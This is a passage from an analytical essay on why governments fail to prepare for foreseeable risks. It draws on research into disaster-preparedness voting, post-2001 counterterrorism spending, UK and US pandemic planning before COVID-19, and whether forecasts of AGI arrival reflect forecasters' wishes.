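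They also asked how likely people would be to re-elect an imaginary governor who had, or hadn't, raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for more prevention or more relief. Spending on prevention raised support 3.3 times as much as spending on relief did. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief. But respondents were judging relief in the abstract, whereas real relief goes to people who have just lost their homes or crops.

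Supporting prevention in a poll is easy, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 state referendums between 1990 and 2022 that legislatures had put on general-election ballots and that dealt only with disaster preparedness. Voters passed nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects in a similar period. One more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%, so the evidence shows that voters don't single out preparedness for rejection, but not that they especially favor it.

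### Why both results can be right

Unlike the surveys, which measured what people wanted, Healy and Malhotra measured how they voted. A voter can want more prevention and still never reward a president for it, because a levee that holds makes no news. In the governor experiment, everyone knew what the governor had spent. Even if prevention wins 3.3 times as much support among people who know about it, relief will win more votes if the number who know about the prevention spending is less than about 30% of the number who know about the relief. For example, if half of all voters know about the relief cheques, about 15% would have to know about the levee for it to win as many votes.

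Politicians also seem to underestimate how much voters care about preparedness. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) reports surveys of the public and state legislators. The public cared equally about preparedness and relief. The legislators thought their constituents cared more about relief, and said they were less responsive to attentive voters' views on preparedness. Legislators who think prevention is unpopular have little reason to advertise it, so voters hear little about it, and the next election seems to confirm the legislators' belief. This cycle could continue even if every legislator privately estimated the odds of a flood correctly.

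One programme provides some evidence that publicity may lead voters to reward disaster preparation. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million under Project Impact, which brought local businesses and officials together to prepare for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because other differences between the counties could explain it. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle whose damage it had helped to limit. Governments could also use a formula that sets money aside automatically, so that funding doesn't depend on voters asking for it.

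### Dread

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate many hazards on qualities such as how controllable, familiar and deadly they were. Several of these ratings rose and fell together, and Slovic called the most important cluster "dread". A hazard scores high on dread if people feel they can't control it, it could kill many at once, and it falls on people who didn't choose it. The higher the score, the more strongly people want the government to reduce the risk.

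In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported that experts' ratings of risk closely followed each hazard's annual deaths, while lay people's did so only moderately. Almost 40% of the people they asked expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous.

Dread could lead to spending through the "probability neglect" that Montgomery and Nelson warn about. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who seems to have coined the term, argues that people who neglect probability demand a large government response even when the risk doesn't warrant one. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, accuse officials of the same mistake. They write that the Department of Homeland Security gave possible targets up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack,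 then added the two. Since risk is probability times loss, a target that nobody will attack should score zero. On this scale it could score 80 and get protection ahead of a less important target that terrorists were certain to hit.

In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, called the same department's methods for estimating the risk of natural hazards "near state of the art" but found none that were adequate for terrorism. So the federal government spent much more on terrorism than on preparing for natural disasters, even though its estimates of disaster risk were better.

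After September 11, 2001, officials' expectations were also the opposite of wishful thinking. They badly wanted no more attacks, but greatly overestimated how many there would be. Intelligence agencies put the number of al-Qaeda operatives in the United States as high as 5,000. Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, later recalled that he and every other security expert had expected dozens of similar attacks over many years.

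Voters seem to know roughly how deadly terrorism is compared with other risks. *Priorities for Preventive Action* (Friedman 2019) surveyed 3,000 Americans about 100 deadly risks, showing them two at a time and asking which caused more deaths, which was more unfair to its victims, and which the government should do more about, among other questions. Their ranking of the risks by deaths was close to the true one, with a correlation of 0.82. They ranked terrorism 51st for deaths, about level with tornadoes, but third among their priorities for public spending. They also ranked it second for unfairness to its victims, behind child abuse, and second for the government's duty to protect people, behind nuclear war.

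This is strong evidence against the idea that people want counterterrorism because they think terrorists kill a lot of people. It is weaker evidence against Sunstein's argument that frightened people pay little attention to the odds, since people can know the odds and still ignore them. Friedman thinks that people are expressing values. They may feel that a murder is a worse wrong than a drowning, and a government that agreed could reasonably pay more to prevent murders. But he concedes that respondents may have used fairness to justify policies they liked for other reasons. An older survey of 122 risk experts and 150 other people, *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, found that differences in how much people wanted done about risks came largely from differences in worry, which depended on how likely they thought the risks were. In both surveys, then, people supported spending on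 events that frightened or outraged them.

### Was the terrorism spending excessive?

Popular support doesn't make the spending worthwhile. Mueller and Stewart avoid guessing the odds of an attack by working backwards from the budget. The number of attacks a year that would have to occur, without any counterterrorism, for a measure to pay for itself is

cost / (share of the risk the measure removes × loss per attack)

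They assume that the $75 billion a year removes 50% of the risk, and that older measures and a more watchful public remove another 45%. They consider these figures generous to the new spending. They value a life at the usual $6–7 million and include indirect losses, such as cancelled travel.

| Kind of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks a year needed to justify $75 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 |
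| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 0.75 |
| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1 trillion | 0.15 |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 0.03 |

In the 12 years after September 2001, 54 cases came to light of Islamist terrorists planning or committing violence in the United States, and they killed 19 people. If all 54 had succeeded and each had done as much damage as the Boston bombers, the loss would have been $2.25 billion a year, about 3% of the added spending on homeland security. Mueller and Stewart doubt that many could have done so. The Cato Institute, a think tank where Mueller is a senior fellow, calculated that homeland security projects would have had to prevent 65,233 murders to break even between 2002 and 2017, a period in which terrorists killed 172 people on American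 soil.

Not every measure looks wasteful. Mueller and Stewart think that reinforced cockpit doors, for example, were worth the money.

#### What the critics say

*Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* (Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues, 2010) suggests that people may value avoiding a death from terrorism at up to twice the usual figure, because they dread it more and can control it less. That would at most halve the numbers in the table, and 150 Boston bombings a year is still implausibly many.

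Another objection is that officials may have foiled attacks that they can't talk about. Mueller and Stewart reply that police agencies are usually eager to announce their successes. Dana Priest, a *Washington Post* reporter, asked officials for even general descriptions of secret plots they had foiled and got none. The objection that security may have discouraged people before they had a plot to foil is harder to answer, because nobody can count those people.

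Mueller and Stewart also leave out the wars that followed the 2001 attacks. If another attack on that scale would lead the United States into $2 trillion of further wars, the spending would break even by preventing one such attack about every 15 years, rather than one every 16 months. They would answer that restraint after an attack is far cheaper than airport scanners.

The nuclear rows matter most. The whole budget was justified if, without it, terrorists would have had a 3% chance each year of destroying the centre of New York. Mueller and Stewart think the chance is very small, but there is no record of past cases from which to estimate it. The economist Kip Viscusi, who has long criticised regulations that cost far more than they save, wouldn't call counterterrorism spending excessive, for a similar reason. *Viscusi on Risk Analysis of Terrorism* quotes him telling an interviewer, "We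 don't have very good numbers on what these risks are." His caution is fair for a nuclear bomb but does little to justify the actual budget because, as Mueller and Stewart point out, most of the money went on guarding against much smaller attacks, such as bombs set off by lone amateurs.

### Does it help to have an enemy to blame?

Friedman's results on fairness suggest another explanation for the contrast. A minister can warn of an attack without admitting fault, because an enemy would be to blame. But a government that plans for the failure of its own policy admits that the policy might fail, as David Cameron would have done by planning for a vote to leave the EU.

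The evidence that governments spend more on threats with a culprit is mixed. In Friedman's survey, tornadoes and terrorism rank about level for deaths, but people wanted much more done about terrorism, which has a culprit. Fraud and violent crime have culprits too, yet spending against them did not soar after 2001 as counterterrorism spending did. By 2008, homeland security spending was $15 billion higher than spending on all crime. Al-Qaeda was already an enemy before September 2001, when the United States spent about $25 billion a year on domestic counterterrorism. Spending soared after al-Qaeda carried out a huge attack, so recent events explain the timing better than the presence of a culprit does.

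People can also blame leaders for failing to stop an attack, which gives leaders a reason to spend heavily whoever the enemy is. But leaders get blamed for natural disasters too, even though there is no enemy. The federal government sent more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast after Katrina, yet the president's party lost heavily in the next two national elections. Healy and Malhotra think early news coverage of the bungled response may have stuck in voters' minds.

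Counterterrorism spending was still high a decade after the September 11 attacks, and the existence of an enemy may do more to explain why. Terrorists can plan another attack, and each arrest reminds people of that, but people get no such reminder during a quiet hurricane season. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The questions differed, but the drop is too large for that to explain all of it. Healy and Malhotra suggest instead that spending stayed high because voters can easily see airport security. But yearly intelligence spending on domestic security also rose by about $15 billion, and voters see very little of that.

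The other half of the explanation, that governments avoid planning for their own failures, fits the case of levees poorly. In January 2005, before Katrina, a paper from California's water department described the flood risk in the state's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb". The department was willing to say that public defences were failing, even though there was no enemy to share the blame. But large-scale action came only after the levees had failed in Louisiana. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control.

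Power cuts would give a cleaner test. Hackers can black out a city, and so can the authorities' failure to replace transformers, but hospitals need the same backup generators either way. A government that bought generators only when planning for hackers would be responding to who would be to blame.

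## Why were governments unprepared for COVID-19?

In 2019 the British government's classified risk assessment contained two scenarios for infectious disease. In one, an influenza pandemic made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people. In the other, a new disease other than influenza infected 2,000 people and killed 200. COVID-19, caused by a new coronavirus, was a disease of the second kind. By June 2023 official figures had recorded more than 225,000 UK deaths involving it.

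Baroness Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), the first from the public inquiry she chairs, concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Influenza topped the government's list of civil emergencies from 2005 onwards. A note for Matt Hancock when he became health secretary in 2018 put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. Dislike can't explain why only influenza had a plan. Nobody wanted a coronavirus either, and if ministers had neglected the futures they disliked, they should have neglected influenza most, since officials expected it to kill 4,100 times as many people as the other kind of outbreak they considered.

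### How the other scenario came to be so small

In 2013 the Department of Health asked its committee on dangerous pathogens about new diseases. The committee thought an outbreak like SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003, was likely. It warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The department still based its scenario solely on SARS, and estimated about 200 deaths.

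Nothing in Hallett's account shows that anyone preferred the smaller number, although wishful thinking could have affected that step, because people deceive themselves most when evidence is ambiguous, as in the shock and money experiments. Officials left the gap because they grouped similar risks under one scenario and assumed that influenza could stand for every pandemic. Their slogan was "ready for flu, ready for anything". Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit that produced the assessments, said the unit didn't have the staff to work through several pandemic scenarios.

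The rule that excluded risks below 1 in 100,000 from the assessment does not explain the lack of preparation. Two dangerous new coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had reached people in the 17 years before COVID-19, and neither had caused a pandemic. By the rule of succession, the chance that the next one would is 1/(2 + 2), or 25%. At one new virus every eight or nine years, that is about 3% a year, the same as the official figure for influenza. Two cases are weak evidence, but even if 3% is ten times too high, the risk was still hundreds of times above the cut-off.

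Hallett agreed with two of the Inquiry's expert witnesses that it was unreasonable to expect the UK to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale. But she criticised the failure to write down a coronavirus pandemic scenario, which was foreseeable after SARS and MERS. According to the published risk assessments, the health department had a national plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for this plan and received only interim documents from two health agencies, and Hallett is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed.

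### A plan for coping with deaths

Even the influenza plan had a major gap. The UK government's 2011 strategy assumed that a new virus would almost certainly spread whatever anyone did, and it aimed to "cope with" up to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. If half the UK's 2020 population had fallen ill and 2.5% of those people had died, the death toll would have been up to 837,500.

Hancock told the Inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a bigger mistake than planning for the wrong virus. He had been in charge of the strategy for 18 months before the pandemic, so it suited him to blame the doctrine. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, "half" agreed. Whitty thought officials had focused too little on stopping a pandemic, but also needed a plan for when everything else failed.

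This looks like a judgement about what was feasible. Influenza spreads quickly, which makes contact tracing hard, so officials could reasonably doubt that it would work. They applied the same doubt to other diseases without checking it. After SARS, Britain's own Health Protection Agency had reported that tracing, quarantine and isolation at home controlled that kind of outbreak even without a vaccine or a rapid test.

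Dislike may have distorted planning for the response more than planning for the disease. The 2011 strategy relied on voluntary compliance and reserved legal compulsion for extreme circumstances, and Hancock said ministers reaffirmed this in 2017. No department worked out what a lockdown would cost or when one would make sense. George Osborne, chancellor until 2016, said nobody thought a lockdown was possible until China imposed one, and that as far as he knew no Western treasury had planned for it. Ministers certainly would have hated to order a lockdown, but if nobody had thought of one, dislike doesn't explain why nobody planned for it. The evidence that dislike affected planning is better for smaller measures. In September 2016 the health department's board recognised that quarantining thousands of people would raise "significant issues", and the department later put its work on East Asian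 quarantine methods on hold to save staff time.

### Was it groupthink?

Hallett blames groupthink among the advisers. She writes in her summary that it "often" undermined advice, but in her detailed list of defects she writes only that it "may" have affected advice.

The scientists who gave evidence mostly described a problem with their instructions. Peter Horby, who chaired the advisory group on new respiratory viruses, said the department set the agenda and nobody encouraged the group to look beyond it. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the same group, said its meetings were so full of assigned tasks that members had no time to consider the unexpected, including viruses other than influenza. The chair of the vaccines committee said that, as far as he knew, the department had never asked the committee about pandemics other than influenza. Jonathan Van-Tam, Horby's predecessor, defended the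 practice because he thought a government committee should answer the questions it is given.

In Bénabou's model of groupthink, people hear bad news and talk one another out of believing it. Here, most of the experts never encountered the bad news. They also shared a reasonable belief, common across the Western world, that influenza was the greatest pandemic threat, and Hallett accepts that it still is. More scientists with the same instructions would not have helped. Oliver Letwin, who oversaw much of the government's resilience work until 2016, said that in retrospect he should have asked whether the experts had "asked the right questions".

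### Cygnus and Alice

In October 2016, more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency bodies and six prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. They concluded that the UK's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals, social care and the services that handle the dead could not expand fast enough. Hospitals also planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would have needed far more support to take them.

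Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) sets out 22 detailed lessons, but suggests only that the right organisations review them to see whether "any further action is appropriate". A committee of ministers under Theresa May discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017, and nobody mentioned the conclusion that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. Ministers did set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, so they weren't ignoring the subject.

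Eight months before Cygnus, officials rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice. The scenario began with three MERS patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its 2015 outbreak, when it quarantined about 17,000 people, and agreed on 12 actions. The health department did not assign the actions to anyone.

| Exercise | Work that followed from it | Position when COVID-19 arrived |
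|---|---|---|
| Cygnus | Draft emergency legislation | Done |
| Cygnus | Plans for handling excess deaths | Partly done |
| Cygnus | Plans to expand health and social care | Not finished |
| Cygnus | Review of the 2011 strategy | Not finished |
| Alice | Briefing paper on South Korea | Not done |
| Alice | Comparison of quarantine with self-isolation | Not done |

By June 2020, 14 of the 22 Cygnus lessons were still incomplete, but the Department of Health and Social Care's *About Exercise Cygnus* states that "actions on all 22 recommendations have been taken forward". Both can be true, since officials can take an action forward without finishing it. A government analysis published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) matches each lesson to work under way, including "business-as-usual" activity, and notes that the lessons and the board's programme don't correspond one for one.

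The unfinished work suggests that familiarity with influenza doesn't fully explain why governments were unprepared. Ministers ranked influenza first among civil emergencies, rehearsed for it, learned that they weren't ready and still left most of the work undone. Cost doesn't explain much of this either. Expanding social care is expensive, but a briefing paper on South Korea would have taken an official a few weeks.

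Some of the influenza work proved useful. The draft legislation gave officials a head start on the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. Their plans for care homes would have helped against either virus, but they never finished them.

### Another unwanted scenario took the staff

The UK government refused to plan for a Leave vote in 2016, but by 2018 it was planning hard for leaving the European Union without a deal. This work, called Operation Yellowhammer, took staff away from pandemic planning. Reed's BBC article *Report could highlight the impact of Brexit on pandemic* mentions almost 20 pieces of pandemic work that the health department slowed, paused or stopped, including preparations for care homes. The pandemic readiness board did not meet from November 2018 to November 2019.

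Yellowhammer worsened delays that had already begun. In August 2017, before the no-deal work had grown, Hammond complained that the health department had committed too few people. In April 2018 ministers postponed the board's deadline by a year. Hallett concluded that the board would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer. Ministers argued that the no-deal work had also helped. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could later move to the pandemic, learned more about supply chains, and stockpiled medicines.

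Ministers who wanted a Brexit deal moved officials onto planning for no deal because it had a date. Short time horizons explain this much better than dislike of a scenario does. A pandemic had a 3% chance of arriving in any year, so postponing work on it until the next year always looked safe. The Cabinet Office had also shifted staff for at least 32 civil emergencies since 2009.

Wishful thinking may have influenced how ministers judged their readiness. Hancock said he found it "reassuring" to hear about Cygnus and the board, because a structure with resources was dealing with the problem, though he may simply have believed what his officials told him. Welsh officials' risk scores showed growing confidence that they could cope with a pandemic, and the head of the Welsh civil service later admitted that the scores had given "inappropriate assurance".

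### The American rehearsal

The United States also rehearsed for influenza. From 13 to 16 August 2019, 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals took part in Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which a bird flu strain from China spread around the world. In the scenario, officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, according to HuffPost.

Most of what went wrong had little to do with the choice of virus. In its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) admitted that it was supposed to lead the response but had no means of directing other departments. It would immediately have to ask Congress for more than $10 billion in new funding. The country could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and would be unable to import them in a pandemic. States didn't know which channels to use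 to request supplies. All of these problems mattered in 2020, so preparing for the wrong pandemic explains less of the failure in the United States than in Britain.

HuffPost, citing *The New York Times*, reported that the Trump administration did little about the lessons. It had little time to act on them, because the official in charge signed his covering message on 9 December 2019, three weeks before news of the outbreak in Wuhan reached American officials. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) made a more serious charge in a report by its Democratic majority, which found that experts had warned for decades of deficiencies in planning. But *After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that four large departments had drawn up a range of plans for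 biological emergencies.

### Countries that had already had a scare

Britain had one confirmed SARS infection in 2003, with no deaths and no onward spread. South Korea's 2015 MERS outbreak began with one traveller returning from the Middle East. It spread through hospitals and killed 38 people. The South Korean government then built spare isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. In January 2020 it soon began finding and isolating people with COVID-19. Taiwan, which had a serious SARS outbreak, also expanded testing quickly and restricted travel early.

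South Korea's plans changed after it suffered a MERS outbreak in 2015. South Koreans had not wanted a coronavirus outbreak before then either, so this is about as close as history comes to changing a country's experience while holding its preferences fixed. Rehearsal was a poor substitute for experience. British officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak in Exercise Alice, with the South Korean example available to them, but did not even write the briefing paper on South Korea's outbreak.

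The preparedness that governments gain from experience can fade, though. SARS killed 44 people in Canada in 2003, and Canada created a national public health agency in response. By 2019 that agency had largely stopped issuing alerts from its early-warning system for outbreaks abroad.

### Money after outbreaks

American preparedness funding also shrank as memory of a crisis faded, but over a longer period. After the 2001 anthrax letters, Congress gave states and cities $940 million through a public health emergency programme in the 2002 budget year, according to Trust for America's Health, a group that tracks these budgets. By 2020 the programme received $675 million. After COVID-19 it rose only to $735 million, less than half of the 2002 sum after inflation. In its 2026 budget proposal, the Trump administration asked Congress to abolish the programme, arguing that states could do the work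 better.

Preparedness can also shrink when emergency funding runs out. During the Ebola epidemic that began in 2013, Congress provided $5.4 billion for treatment and prevention, according to Pulse Uganda's *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*. Some of it went to the office that later ran Crimson Contagion. As the money ran out in early 2018, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention prepared to cut its overseas outbreak work from 49 countries to ten.

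In Britain the government published a new resilience framework in December 2022, with the pandemic barely over. The official in charge of crisis response told the Inquiry that the framework came with no new money and that "there might be less money". Governments also set up a Pandemic Fund at the World Bank in 2022 to help poorer countries prepare. It offered roughly $1.4 billion in its first three rounds of grants, between 2023 and 2025. The World Bank and the World Health Organization had estimated the shortfall in preparedness funding at $10.5 billion a year.

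Pandemics were no more welcome in 2020 than in 2002, so the decline points to neglect between crises and not to dislike.

### Did preparedness make a difference?

All this assumes that better preparation would have saved lives. Some early evidence suggested that preparation had not done so. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University, working with the Economist Intelligence Unit, published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first and the UK second. In 2020 Abbey and colleagues found that the ranking predicted little about how rich countries performed early in the pandemic. Aitken and colleagues found that countries with higher scores had reported more cases and deaths.

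Raw death counts make a poor test, however. Suppose COVID-19 kills 2% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of younger ones, and that everyone catches it. A country where 20% of people are over 65 loses 0.48% of its population, while one where 4% are over 65 loses 0.18%. The older country's death rate is 2.7 times as high, even though it did nothing worse. If the younger country also records only half its deaths, the older country's rate appears 5.5 times as high. Countries with high scores tend to be rich, with old populations and good records, so differences in both age and record-keeping make them look worse than they should.

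Ledesma and colleagues (*BMJ Global Health*, 2023) compared each country's excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number whatever the recorded cause, with the number expected for its age structure. After these corrections, countries with higher preparedness scores did better. This reverses the early result, but it doesn't show that preparation was the cause, because a capable government will tend to have both a high score and a good response. A large study in *The Lancet* in 2022 also adjusted for age and other factors. It found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates, but it did find one for trust in government and in other people.

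The index is also a poor guide to any single country. The United States had the top score but lost far more people for its size than most other rich countries. Britain also ranked high, but Hallett writes that anyone who asked what it was prepared for would have been told it was "prepared to implement the 2011 Strategy".

### What governments have rebuilt and cut

In March 2025 the US health department cancelled about $11 billion of pandemic-era grants to states and other bodies. Courts restored some of the grants. That August the department began winding down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA vaccines were among the first to arrive in 2020. The United States also left the World Health Organization in January 2026.

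Most other governments have moved towards more cooperation, at least on paper. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. Governments promised to share vaccines and other supplies more fairly and to improve prevention. But they left the hardest question to a separate annex, which is meant to set out how to share samples of dangerous pathogens and the products companies make from them. The agreement can't open for signature until they adopt that annex, and it needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

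In Britain, officials have corrected some of the mistakes Hallett identified. The 2022 risk assessment included broader pandemic scenarios, and in autumn 2025 the government ran Exercise Pegasus, its first national pandemic exercise on this scale since Cygnus. It simulated an outbreak of an enterovirus rather than influenza. Hallett recommended holding such an exercise at least every three years, and Pegasus came nine years after Cygnus. She also recommended an independent body for civil emergencies and outside "red teams" to challenge officials' plans.

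The government now reports its progress on these recommendations on a public dashboard (Cabinet Office, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations*, 2025), which should make it harder to hide unfinished work behind a phrase like "taken forward". Social care still looks weak. Ten years after participants in Cygnus pointed out its fragility, the Nuffield Trust's *Better prepared perhaps, but no more resilient* (2026) argues that another pandemic would expose it again, as COVID-19 did.

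## Do AI forecasts lean towards what the forecaster wants?

Britain's pandemic planning rested on the belief that the next pandemic would be influenza. Plans for AI also rest on beliefs, especially about how soon companies will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. If people's wishes shape those beliefs, they skew the plans from the start.

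Wishful thinking about AI is harder to test for than wishful thinking about cards, because everyone likes winning a dollar but people want different things from AI. A person might want it soon because they hope it will cure their illness, or late because they expect it to take their job, and many people feel both ways.

### Just in time to live forever

The best-known test concerns the "Maes–Garreau law", which Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, named in 2007. It holds that people predict a welcome technology will arrive just before they would otherwise die. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the MIT researcher Pattie Maes looked at people who publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers. The dates they gave matched the years they would turn seventy, but nobody kept the data.

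Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the law on predictions of human-level AI. Of the 257 predictions they had collected from 1950 onwards, 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. For 55 of these predictions, he and Sotala could also estimate when the predictor would die. Twelve of the 55 (22%) put human-level AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. If predictions were spread evenly over the 60 years around each person's expected death, about 17% would fall in that window, so the data show little sign of clustering.

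AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, later checked the same collection in a simpler way, by correlating forecasters' ages with how many years away they expected AI to be. The correlation was −0.017. It would have been −1 if everyone had expected AI in the year they turned 80, because a 30-year-old would then have said 50 years and a 70-year-old would have said 10.

Armstrong and Sotala found that about a third of the predictions they examined put AI 16 to 25 years away. The cynical explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work matter but too far off for anyone to check during their career. That would be a form of self-interest unrelated to wanting AI.

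Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) found that they had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how people reached their predictions, not whether they were experts. Some people, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong then regrouped the data. Among researchers working on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeated the mistaken comparison. The test of the Maes–Garreau law doesn't depend on the misread column.

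The negative result rules out only one supposed motive, the wish to escape death, and human-level AI wouldn't directly save anyone's life in the way that copying a mind into a computer might. AI Impacts suggested the better test of checking whether people who think AI will be good for society also expect it sooner.

### What European experts want and expect

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-round Delphi study conducted in mid-2024 with 29 European specialists in AI policy, mostly academics, think-tank staff and EU officials. In the first round, participants rated statements about the future on two scales, from very unlikely to very likely and from very undesirable to very desirable. About 22 people answered each question, so each person accounts for nearly five percentage points of a result.

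| Statement | Likely | Unlikely | Desirable | Undesirable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 81% | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| Robust global governance of AI will exist by the end of the decade | 28% | 37% | 86% | 5% |
| Safety concerns will severely restrict larger and more capable models in the next few years | 9% | 46% | 48% | 24% |
| The EU's rules will hinder innovation and drive companies and workers elsewhere | 19% | 46% | 5% | 76% |

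The experts also wanted citizens to have more say over AI, for example through citizens' panels, but were less confident that this would happen. On most of these questions they expected what they didn't want, which is the reverse of wishful thinking.

The last row is the exception, since the experts disliked the prospect of EU rules driving companies away and tended to doubt it would happen. Only two of the 22 people in that round came from industry, and a panel of executives who disliked the rules might have called the same outcome likely. The other rows have a similar problem, because someone who wants stronger regulation has a reason to warn that regulators are falling behind. Hardly anyone on the panel hoped for the opposite, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the experts were being pessimistic or judging well.

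### Companies, academics, forecasters and the public

The leaders of AI companies expect AGI much sooner than most specialists do. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI before Donald Trump's second term ends in January 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collected these statements, surveys the public and runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff, policy specialists and "superforecasters", people who did very well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

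By spring 2026 the median expert on the panel expected AGI in 2050, if it came this century, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. Under the panel's demanding definition, AI has to beat a professional in the top 10% at nearly all the non-physical work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Forecast dates depend heavily on the definition. In the survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

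The table combines results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who expect AI to be good for the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Median year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
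| Median chance by 2050 of an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

In the first two rows, the more a group expects AI to do good, the sooner it expects progress, which looks like the result AI Impacts proposed to check for. But in the third row, the groups that expect more good also expect more harm. That fits a belief that AI will matter a great deal better than it fits wishful thinking, which should make people expect less harm. Three groups are also far too few to establish a pattern, and the comparison that matters is between individuals.

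If working for an AI company made people believe in rapid progress, industry staff should forecast faster progress than other experts, but the Institute found little difference between expert groups. Across its early questions, only 32 of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. However, only 20 of its 76 industry respondents worked for one of five leading AI companies. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared staff from organisations that build the most capable models with economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Again, people disagreed much more within groups than between them. The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year.

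For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI could automate AI research and so improve itself faster and faster. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them were found through personal networks and recommendations. Nobody has yet seen an intelligence explosion, so wishes may influence forecasts of one more than they influence forecasts of GDP. Still, academics and company researchers take the possibility seriously enough to write about it together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several universities.

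### Why a gap between groups doesn't prove bias

Even a large gap between the forecasts of company staff and academics could arise without anyone fooling themselves or changing their mind, if people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join AI companies. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 researchers expect AGI within ten years and 500 expect it much later. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second take jobs at AI companies, 200 of the companies' 250 researchers (80%) expect AGI within ten years, compared with 300 of the 750 researchers outside (40%).

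Company staff also see models before the public does. In the interviews, 10 of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models internal if they are good at AI research. If companies do this, outsiders who expect slow progress might be badly informed, even if they are impartial.

### Two accusations

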